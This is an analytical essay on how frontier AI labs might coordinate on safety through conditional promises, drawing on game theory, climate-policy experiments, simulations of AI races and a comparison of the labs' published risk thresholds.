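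These theorems show that conditional promises can support cooperation, not that players will cooperate. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the same games, because in the prisoner's dilemma it gives each lab the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Kalai and colleagues compare the coordination problem to a real estate office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. In practice the two would talk first. The theorems also assume that everyone can read the commitments, that all players know what each outcome is worth to the others, and that nobody can back out. The last assumption holds for a submitted program, but a company's board can usually reverse its decisions.

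Matching exact texts is fragile too. Two labs whose lawyers had drafted the same promise in slightly different words would end up racing. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that looks at behaviour instead. With a small probability *ε* it cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it does whatever the other program does against it, which it finds out by simulation. Let *p* be the probability that A's program cooperates with B's, and *q* the probability that B's cooperates with A's. If each merely copied the other, the only requirement would be *p* = *q*, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. This is "I will if you will" again. With Oesterheld's program,

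*p* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*) × *q*

*q* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*) × *p*

and the only solution is *p* = *q* = 1. However small *ε* is, a little unconditional cooperation removes the outcome where nobody acts. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability *ε*, so the risk is small.

Programs that simulate each other are more robust, but they can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. For labs, the nearest equivalent of *ε* is perhaps a modest safety measure that a lab adopts without waiting for others, though a single visible step is not quite the same as a random one inside a simulation.

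### Secrets that get in the way

Labs know things about themselves that their rivals don't, and this can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise want. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how with an example about war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and country 1 can't tell which.

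An example with made-up numbers, not taken from the paper, shows where the deal fails. The territory is worth 1, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and will accept nothing less, while a weak one will accept 0.2. Country 1 believes there is a one in three chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 from war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.6. So country 1 offers 0.2, and if country 2 is strong, they fight a war that reduces their combined payoff by 0.2.

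Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Without inspections, country 1 wouldn't risk an attack, because it doesn't know which of two places to hit and a wrong guess would leave it worse off. Once country 2 has proved its strength, country 1 will offer exactly 0.6, which is no better for country 2 than war. Country 2 would therefore gain nothing from disclosure and would expose itself to an attack, so it keeps its secret and the war goes ahead.

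People who can prove something are usually under pressure to reveal it, because others take silence as bad news. A lab that refused to show its models' capabilities would presumably seem to have passed the limit. In the war example, this pressure fails because one inspection reveals two things. It could fail for AI labs too, because the training records a lab opened to show that it was below a capability threshold might also show rivals how to build better models.

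DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional too. Each player's device discloses that player's secrets to another player only if the other's device is the agreed one, which discloses in return and follows the agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing to that player and punishes it. For example, country 2 can now admit inspectors on condition that country 1 has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong opponent 0.7. Both are then 0.1 better off than in a war with a strong country 2. Country 1 has to give up the right to exploit what it learns, as well as disclose in return, because its strength is already public and it has little to reveal. A leading lab would probably need the same assurance from a laggard that it won't exploit what it learns.

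They prove that with such devices the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them, given what it privately knows, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), conditional commitments without disclosure support only the ones in which no player would gain by lying about what it knows.

This approach rests on the strong assumptions that players can withhold information but can't forge it, and that they can read and rely on each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this. They also warn that a program may give away its secrets by letting its rival read its text. One of their suggestions is a sealed box in which copies of the two programs inspect each other and report only their decisions.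 If a copy tries to pass on anything that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. An embedded evaluator would do much the same for AI labs, but they would have to trust a third party, which the sealed box is designed to avoid.

### Letting the laxest limit bind everyone

No inspector can check how strict a limit a lab really wants. A lab that would be content with six months of extra testing might say it wants only two, hoping the others will do most of the waiting. A simple rule removes this temptation among the labs that take part.

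*Price Carbon—I Will If You Will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015), a paper on climate policy, starts with a game for ten players who have $10 each. Every dollar that a player puts into a common pot doubles, and the players share the total equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets back only 20 cents of it, so selfish players contribute nothing. If the players instead make pledges, and a referee makes everyone contribute the lowest amount pledged, *m* dollars, each player ends up with 10 + *m* dollars. Pledging the full $10 can't lose money, whatever the others do, and if everyone does it they all finish with $20. This works even though the players are as selfish as before, but how real people behave in such games is a question for experiments.

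The version for carbon prices works the same way. Suppose each ton of emissions does $50 of damage, spread evenly over ten identical countries. A selfish country acting alone will charge its polluters only $5 a ton, the damage it suffers itself. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft propose that each country name the price it is willing to charge if all the others charge it too, with the lowest price named binding everyone. Under this rule, which they call a common commitment, every country names $50. The equivalent for labs is a laxest-limit rule. Each lab names the strictest limit it wants everyone, itself included, to observe, and the laxest of these applies to all.

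To see why honesty benefits a lab even when the labs want different things, suppose its ideal common limit is *t* months of testing, and it likes other limits less the further they are from *t* in either direction. Let *m* be the lowest number any other lab names.

- If *t* is no higher than *m*, naming *t* gives the lab exactly what it wants.
- If *t* is higher than *m*, the limit will be *m*. Naming a bigger number changes nothing, and naming one below *m* moves the limit further from *t*.

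The lab can't do better than to name *t*, whatever the others say. But it should name the limit it likes best, which may be laxer than the strictest one it would tolerate.

The rule needs a single scale on which a stricter limit means roughly the same thing to everyone. MacKay and colleagues recall that the Kyoto climate negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts and agreed on none, so countries made their own pledges, which ranged from an 8% cut to a 10% increase. A carbon price suits countries of different sizes better. Labs would also need to choose a scale that suits all of them, because a cap on training compute, for instance, would not restrict a lab that is short of chips. Somebody also has to enforce the agreement. MacKay and colleagues compare individual pledges to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, where enforcement would achieve nothing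 because everyone already drives at the speed they like.

### Three labs and a holdout

This example uses invented numbers. Labs A, B and C are choosing how many months of extra testing to do before their next release. For each month a lab waits, it loses 3 units of value and every lab, itself included, gains 2. But waiting by any lab benefits A only up to month 6, B up to month 4 and C up to month 2. We assume for now that labs keep any pledge they sign.

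A lab that waits alone gives up 3 and gets 2 each month, a net loss of 1. When all three wait, each gives up 3 and gets 6, a net gain of 3 a month as long as it still values the waiting. Under the laxest-limit rule, A names six months, B four and C two, so all three wait two months and gain 6 each. C has no reason to lie, because naming one month would reduce its gain to 3, and naming four would reduce it to zero, since it would give up 12 for benefits of 12.

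C can do better by staying out, because A and B still have a reason to cooperate without it. Each gains 4 and loses 3 for every month they both wait, and the rule has them wait four months, which is B's limit. C values only the first two months, but in each of those it gains 2 from each waiting lab, for a total of 8, and loses nothing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
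| All three wait two months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All three wait two months, then A and B wait two more | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A and B wait four months, C stays out | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A and B would like to threaten not to wait at all unless C does. If C believed them, it would join, because it would get 6 by joining and 0 by refusing. But once C has refused, A and B would each lose 4 by carrying out the threat, and C knows this. The same threat works in Tennenholtz's program because the program runs as written, whereas companies can change their minds. If A and B's agreement requires three signatures and C doesn't sign, they can sign a new one for two labs the next day.

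So the rule makes it safe to be honest about the limit, but it doesn't make joining attractive. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft describe a related problem with carbon pricing. Oil exporters, among others, might name a price of zero and bring everyone else's price down to zero too. They propose letting a "coalition of the willing" set the price and reward or punish the rest. They add that formal procedures for choosing the coalition create awkward incentives. A party may, for example, name a low limit because it wants to be left out.

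A and B could bring C in by compensating it. C needs a little more than 2 to make up for giving up its free ride, and A and B together gain at least 4 when it joins. If each gave C 1.5, C would have 9 instead of 8, and A and B would each have at least 4.5 instead of 4. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft propose a climate fund for poor countries on the same principle. Between labs, the compensation might be computing time or safety tools. But every lab would then have a reason to pretend to be reluctant.

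### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, a plain promise to keep to a common speed fails because every lab gains by speeding up again. But each lab in the model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't react to a rival's breach. Real labs can react, which changes how much a lab gains from a breach.

Suppose that two labs face the prisoner's dilemma every month. Each holds back until it notices that the other has raced, and then races permanently. A cheating lab gets 4 a month instead of 3 until its rival notices, *L* months later, and 1 a month from then on. Let *δ* be the weight that a lab gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. Averaged over time with these weights, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *δ*<sup>*L*</sup>) + *δ*<sup>*L*</sup> a month, against 3 for keeping the promise. The promise holds if

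*δ*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 1/3

If the labs play the game only once, *δ*, the weight a lab gives to next month, is zero and the promise fails. If *δ* is 0.9, the promise survives as long as labs discover cheating within ten months. If *δ* is 0.7, they must discover it within three. *δ* reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next month. A lab that sees a 30% chance every month that someone will win the race for good has a *δ* of at most 0.7. An agreement therefore gets harder to sustain as labs come to believe the race is nearly over, which may be when they need it most.

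The threat to race is believable here because racing is each lab's best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in a richer setting. In their pacing equilibrium, if one firm moves ahead, the other races until it catches up, while the leader slows or pauses once it is as far above the safety line as it wants to be. Each firm's strategy depends only on where the two firms and the safety line currently stand, and each response is in the firm's own interest rather than an act of revenge. They also show how the prospect of both firms racing later can make restraint worthwhile now.

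### Conditions for a workable promise

Labs that have no program to bind them need a promise that meets five conditions.

1. The trigger has to be observable, so "if the others slow down" is too vague. "If an outside evaluator certifies that each of the others spends less than a fifth of its compute on capability research" is something that labs can act on.

2. Enough labs have to take part for restraint to pay those who practise it. In the three-lab example, *k* waiting labs gain 2*k* − 3 each a month, so two are enough and one is not. A minimum of two is also the only one that A and B would stick to if C refused. Real labs would have to consider whether a lab outside the agreement could overtake them or cause a disaster by itself, and either possibility raises the number.

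3. The others have to detect cheating before it has paid for itself. How long they have depends on how much a cheat gains each month, how much it loses afterwards, and how much it cares about the future. They have less time still if the cheat keeps its head start after they respond.

4. The response to a breach has to be one that the other labs would really carry out. Threatening to abandon the agreement forever is hard to believe when those who remain still gain from it. A shorter suspension can be enough. If C secretly skips a month of waiting while A and B wait, it gets 4 instead of 3. If nobody waits the month after, C loses 3, provided that it still values waiting then. The suspension costs A and B only 1 each compared with carrying on without C, whereas refusing to wait at all would have cost them 4 each.

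5. The labs need rules for ending the agreement. C stops valuing restraint after month 2, so a breach in that month goes unpunished, and C will cheat. A and B can foresee this, which leaves them with little to threaten C with in month 1 either. Any agreement with a known last day has this problem if the labs think that far ahead. It is less severe when the end depends on an event that nobody can date exactly, such as the safety milestone in Pachocki's proposal, but then somebody other than the labs should probably decide when they have reached it. A lab also needs a way out if an outsider passes the limit. The notice period should be long enough for the others to respond, because a lab that could leave overnight could prepare its sprint in secret and start with a lead.

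## Experiments and simulations of conditional promises

The labs in the examples so far calculate correctly and care only about themselves. Economists have put real people into similar positions and found that they cooperate more than theory predicts in some conditions and fail badly in others. The subjects were mostly students playing for a few tens of euros or dollars, and most of the studies were about climate policy, so the experiments can test how a type of agreement works but can't show what an AI company would do.

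Encouragingly, the economists Li and Noussair of the University of Arizona report that the most common behaviour in such games is to cooperate if and only if others do. They also report that the share of people who behave this way is about the same in groups of different sizes.

### A danger that nobody can locate

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

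Some groups knew exactly how many chips they needed. Others knew only a range, and a computer picked the number at random after they had bought their chips. Before buying, all the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges weren't binding. Ten groups played each version:

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
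|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one group out of thirty had any chance of escaping it, and that chance was 7%.

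Theory predicts this sudden collapse. Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe whatever number the computer picks. A student who buys one €1 chip fewer saves 95 cents, because the chip would have paid 5 cents back. If the range is *R* chips wide, the missing chip also adds 1/*R* to the probability of losing €15. Buying it is worthwhile only if

15/*R* ≥ 0.95

which means that *R* can be at most 15.8. A range of 10 passes this test and a range of 20 fails it. With the narrow range, the students are in an assurance game, and with the wide one they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Failure is expensive. If all the students in a 140 to 160 group had bought 16 chips, each would have finished with €32. If they all bought only the ten cheap ones, each finished with €20.

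Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups cooperate just as well when they don't know how large the loss will be, but fail to cooperate when they don't know where the danger starts. This suggests that labs could disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be and still cooperate if they agreed on what would trigger it. Unlike the labs, however, the students all had the same information about the odds.

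Could research rescue cooperation by locating the danger partway through? Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 40 groups of six people. Everyone started with $40 and paid $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a required amount, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Ten groups knew that the amount was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240, until twenty of them got an unexpected warning before round six that narrowed the range:

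| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

The vaguer warning made no significant difference. The more precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game to about the level of the groups that had known the amount all along. The improvement from 42% to 61% could still be due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, which left them with a 50% risk. Another $2 from each member would have eliminated that risk, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough to do so.

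Research that locates a danger therefore seems to do little for cooperation until it is quite precise. Narrowing the range from 100–200 chips to 140–160 removes four fifths of the uncertainty, but it didn't help a single group avoid the loss. The precision a group needs also depends on the stakes. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a loss of €150 instead of €15 would make cooperation stable with a range up to 158 chips wide, while more expensive chips would require a narrower range. An AI disaster could cost a lab everything, but restraint is expensive too, so these experiments can't establish how precise a dangerous-capability test has to be.

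Labs can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting an exact limit themselves, such as an amount of training compute. But crossing an agreed limit doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so fear of disaster no longer deters labs from crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural penalty is too uncertain to deter anyone, the parties have to impose their own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions for this purpose.

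### One limit for everyone, or one for each

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three things parties could negotiate about. Groups of four players in Munich could invest in a project that benefited all of them, but each player earned the most by investing nothing and relying on the others. The players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. They could refuse to negotiate, and those who took part had three minutes to exchange proposals by computer.

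In one version, each player decided individually how much to promise, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. In another, the players had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate contribution for each of them, which is what the Kyoto negotiators attempted. The last version used the laxest-limit rule, so the lowest minimum that any participant named applied to all of them. These were the average investments, as a percentage of what would have been best for the group:

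| What the players negotiated | Computer enforced promises | Nobody enforced promises |
|---|---|---|
| Individual promises | 45% | 34% |
| A separate contribution for each player | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

A common minimum without enforcement did at least as well as individual promises or separate contributions did with enforcement. Enforcement also helped the common minimum most, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for individual promises and 14 for separate contributions. When people promise little on their own, having a computer hold them to it doesn't make them invest much more.

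The players who negotiated separate contributions failed instead because they couldn't settle who should give more. Only 43% of their negotiations ended in agreement, although those who agreed committed to 87% of the ideal amount on average. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, this problem disappeared, and separate contributions did as well as a common minimum (58% and 57%). Labs are far from identical, which is an argument for having them negotiate one simple limit.

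However, the experiment's payoffs favored the laxest-limit rule in one respect. Two of the players gained from further investment until the group's total reached 300 units, and the other two until it reached 340. The lowest minimum that any of the four had a selfish reason to name was therefore 75 units each, which would produce a total of 300, the best outcome for the group. None of the players had interests like those of the oil exporters that might bring a common carbon price down to zero.

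Free-riding was less common than the incentives would suggest. When promises were enforceable, 82% of players joined the negotiations over a common minimum, even though a player who expected the other three to reach an agreement would have earned more by staying out. The richest player, for example, would have finished with 296 units instead of 245 by staying out if the others had then committed themselves to 80 each. Without enforcement, breaking a promise carried no penalty, but players still invested about two thirds of what they had promised. Purely selfish players would have invested nothing. It is hard to say whether a company's board would keep its promises to the same extent.

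### Offers that a player can raise safely

A common minimum does not account for differences between players. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) tests a rule that does. In every round, each player sends two messages of the form "I am willing to contribute *x* units if in total *y* units are contributed." The rule then searches for a set of contributions that satisfies at least one message from every player.

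Suppose labs A, B and C each do two months of extra testing before a release. Each could offer "two months if the total is six", which protects the current arrangement, and add "three months if the total is nine". If all three make the higher offer, each can move up to three months. If C makes only the lower offer, the total can't reach nine, so A and B stay at two months and lose nothing by having offered more. In the experiment, players who could send only one message contributed less in the early rounds but later caught up.

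When players knew what the project was worth to each other, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning nobody could have done better without somebody else doing worse. Contributions were also significantly higher than when players just chose how much to give. But when players didn't know each other's payoffs, voluntary giving did equally well. Labs are in this second position, since none can see how much a rival really values restraint. Groups still contributed a fair amount under both rules, so the result casts doubt on the mechanism's advantage but not on the groups' ability to cooperate.

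*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the theory to players who can contribute in several ways at once. A lab could then offer some combination of testing time, shared safety research and a cap on compute. Oechssler also reports that in an experiment by Casari and others, the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15, more than the number of frontier labs. The organisers of an appeal for Ukraine used a related rule to raise more than €60,000. People promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much.

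Each player has to be able to bind itself to its promise, but the mechanism doesn't need an authority that can enforce an agreement between them. Oechssler suggests that countries could bind themselves through national laws, and that contracts or refundable deposits could work on a smaller scale. A lab could perhaps pay a deposit to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. The deposit would have to be enormous to matter to a company that expects to win the race.

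### A simulated race

Players in these experiments who contribute more than the others end up with less money, but they don't fall behind in a race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a race in which developers can fall behind by taking precautions. Two developers compete to complete about 100 steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A developer that takes precautions pays a small cost at each step and moves at speed 1. One that skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

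The prize is so large that the smaller costs and revenues hardly matter. Measured as a share of the prize per unit of time, two careful developers get ½ each. Two reckless ones get (1 − *p*) × *s*/2 each, because they finish sooner but may lose it all. If only one is reckless, it gets (1 − *p*) × *s* and the careful one gets almost nothing. Both developers are therefore better off being careful together when

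*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Careful behaviour doesn't necessarily spread at that point. The simulation has a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. In such a population, carefulness tends to win if it earns more than recklessness against an even mix of the two, and this happens only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If reckless developers are 50% faster, both developers prefer to race when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make them careful without any agreement. Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off being careful, but they tend to end up reckless.

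Han and colleagues then let the players sign a mutual promise to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign. There are five strategies:

- Punishers sign and keep the promise, and they slow down a partner that breaks it, at some cost to their own speed.
- Loyal signers keep the promise too, but leave the punishing to others.
- Cheats sign and then skip the precautions.
- Open racers refuse to sign and skip the precautions.
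- Independents refuse to sign but take the precautions anyway.

Punishers and loyal signers make a conditional commitment, since they race if the other player refuses to sign. Open racers dominate the population when the risk is low, punishers when it is in the middle range, and independents when it is higher. The promise helps in the middle range because players who refuse to sign can no longer free-ride. At a 60% risk, for instance, an open racer that meets a punisher gets 0.3, while two punishers get 0.5 each.

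The results depend on how much punishing a cheat slows the punisher. In the main scenarios, punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher's speed falls only from 1 to 0.7, it still moves faster than the cheat. If punishing stops the punisher completely, some cheats survive. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results. Between labs, cutting off a cheat's access to shared safety tools would presumably do little harm to the labs that impose it, whereas dropping one's own precautions to catch up harms everyone.

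Han and colleagues also simulate punishing every reckless developer, whether or not it has promised anything. When punishment does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the punished, it makes developers careful even when the risk is so low that both would do better by racing. They call this over-regulation and see the freedom not to sign as a way to avoid it. But they count only the developers' payoffs, and in their model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. By that standard, a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable. If the public or the other developer suffered too, restraint would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and the freedom not to sign would be harder to defend.

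Having only two players also makes the promise look stronger than it would be among three or more. With two players, a punisher can be careful if its partner signs and race if its partner doesn't. But if labs A and B have signed and C hasn't, A and B can't be careful with each other while racing against C.

### From players to companies

A regulator in Han and colleagues' simulation doesn't need to know how dangerous the technology is, because the players learn which strategy gives the highest payoff and adopt it. In the poker-chip experiment, by contrast, uncertainty about the danger destroyed cooperation. The difference is that the simulated players repeatedly copy successful strategies, with payoffs that already reflect the true risk, while the students in the experiment had only one chance. Labs would also have only one chance if an AI disaster were severe enough.

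Labs might find it easier to cooperate than the students in these experiments did. The students were anonymous, and Schmidt and Ockenfels changed the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate later. A handful of well-known companies can do both. But executives may find a costly promise harder to keep, because they would be giving up other people's money rather than a few euros of their own, and might have to explain to investors why a rival is now ahead.

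The effect of inequality is harder to judge. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which software made three members of each group contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing. Once the players were free to choose, those who had kept their money still gave much less. But when players could announce what they intended to give in the remaining rounds, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones trusted them, and the group was far more likely to succeed. A leading lab might likewise reassure the others by offering to do more than they do, but unlike the richer players, it would be giving up a lead it might never regain.

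The experiments also counted only the group's total contributions, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one by contributing more. A careful lab can't make up for a reckless rival, because the rival's models can still cause a disaster. The experiments that enforced promises also did so perfectly, because the computer didn't let anyone invest less than they had promised.

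## Where the labs' published thresholds agree and differ

The players in the experiments all faced the same rules, set by the experimenters, whereas AI companies write their own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the company can reduce them. Each company could choose what to measure, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed the thresholds. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

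The companies did not promise to pick the same thresholds, and no company's promise depended on another's. Their promises most resemble the individual promises in Schmidt and Ockenfels' game, which achieved less than a common minimum did. But individual promises can turn out alike, and the labs would have to do little more than sign a common commitment if their thresholds already matched.

### Nine elements in twelve policies

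METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and has compared them since. By December 2025 twenty companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published policies. The March figures come from METR's earlier edition of the same comparison:

| Element | Policies in March 2025 | Policies in December 2025 |
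|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

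All twelve companies have some safeguards, some oversight and a plan for revising their policies, which are among the easiest things to promise. Fewer say when they would stop developing a model. In December 2025, Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI had no such condition. xAI's omission matters most for an agreement because xAI is a frontier lab.

These counts record whether a policy has an element, and a weak version counts as much as a strong one. METR warns that the policies differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use over catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. The December count also covers a version of Anthropic's policy that has since been replaced. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the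 next level of capability. Since February 2026, most of what Anthropic promises about delay has depended on what its competitors do, so a yes-or-no table can no longer easily represent its policy.

Some of the similarity comes from the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Neither specifies where the thresholds should be, so two companies could both comply while setting very different ones. The companies' policies also influenced the laws, and GovAI describes those policies as a foundation for them.

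### The same dangers in different words

The table below summarizes three labs' thresholds. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026 but still used its categories to classify a model in September. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

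| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| **Cyberattack** | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many well-protected systems, with unknown flaws and no human guidance | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
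| **Automated AI research** | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: is worth a capable mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: matches a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities |

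The labs agree most on biological and chemical weapons. All three worry about people without rare expertise or great resources, and respond with safeguards against misuse and protection against model theft. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users exempt from them, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them.

Two labs could still disagree about the same model. Suppose a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making enough of a known poison to kill a few people, but can't help with releasing it. Read literally, OpenAI's High threshold covers this model because the model can help a novice create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold doesn't, because it requires help with deployment and the potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm to expect. OpenAI says it sets all its thresholds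 with severe harm in mind, so its testers might interpret the High threshold more narrowly.

Labs also use the same level names for different capabilities. Microsoft gives its top rating, Critical, to a model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI rates help for novices as High, the lower of its two levels. If both companies agreed to stop at "Critical", they would stop at different points.

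OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use fixed baselines for weapons risks, so a rival's release can't change the comparison. OpenAI measures a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a lab instead measured its model against whatever people could already get elsewhere, each new release would make the next one look less dangerous. Meta may be more exposed to this problem, since it considers how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack.

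The labs' thresholds differ much more on cyberattack. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was about to release. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The same hacking ability in an Anthropic model would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

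That doesn't mean Anthropic would have released it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of a leap in hacking ability, and that Amodei has since cited the delay as evidence that the company makes sacrifices for safety. But a competitor could not have predicted the decision from Anthropic's thresholds, so it could not have made its own promise conditional on that decision.

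Astra also exposed a gap in OpenAI's policy, which set a threshold for Critical capabilities without specifying the safeguards required at that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response. When Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival that made a promise conditional on OpenAI's safeguards at this level would not have learned what they were until 2026.

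Anthropic and OpenAI set different numbers in their thresholds for automated research. Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks to develop in 2024. Doubling the pace, as Anthropic's threshold requires, would cut that to 10 weeks, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires 4. If both labs measured from 2024, a lab that needed between 4 and 10 weeks could be past Anthropic's threshold but not fast enough for OpenAI's. However, OpenAI measures from 2024, while Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Google DeepMind gives no number for a "substantial" acceleration.

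The labs also disagree about which dangers need thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument for the removal "entirely unpersuasive". Google DeepMind did the opposite and included a category for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework.

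### Several verdicts on one threshold

Even if labs agreed on how to define a threshold, they might still disagree about whether a company had crossed it. For example, several parties judged the same company against Anthropic's threshold for automated research within a few days of one another and reached different conclusions.

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's August report. METR had access to a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Cotra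 works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted evidence.

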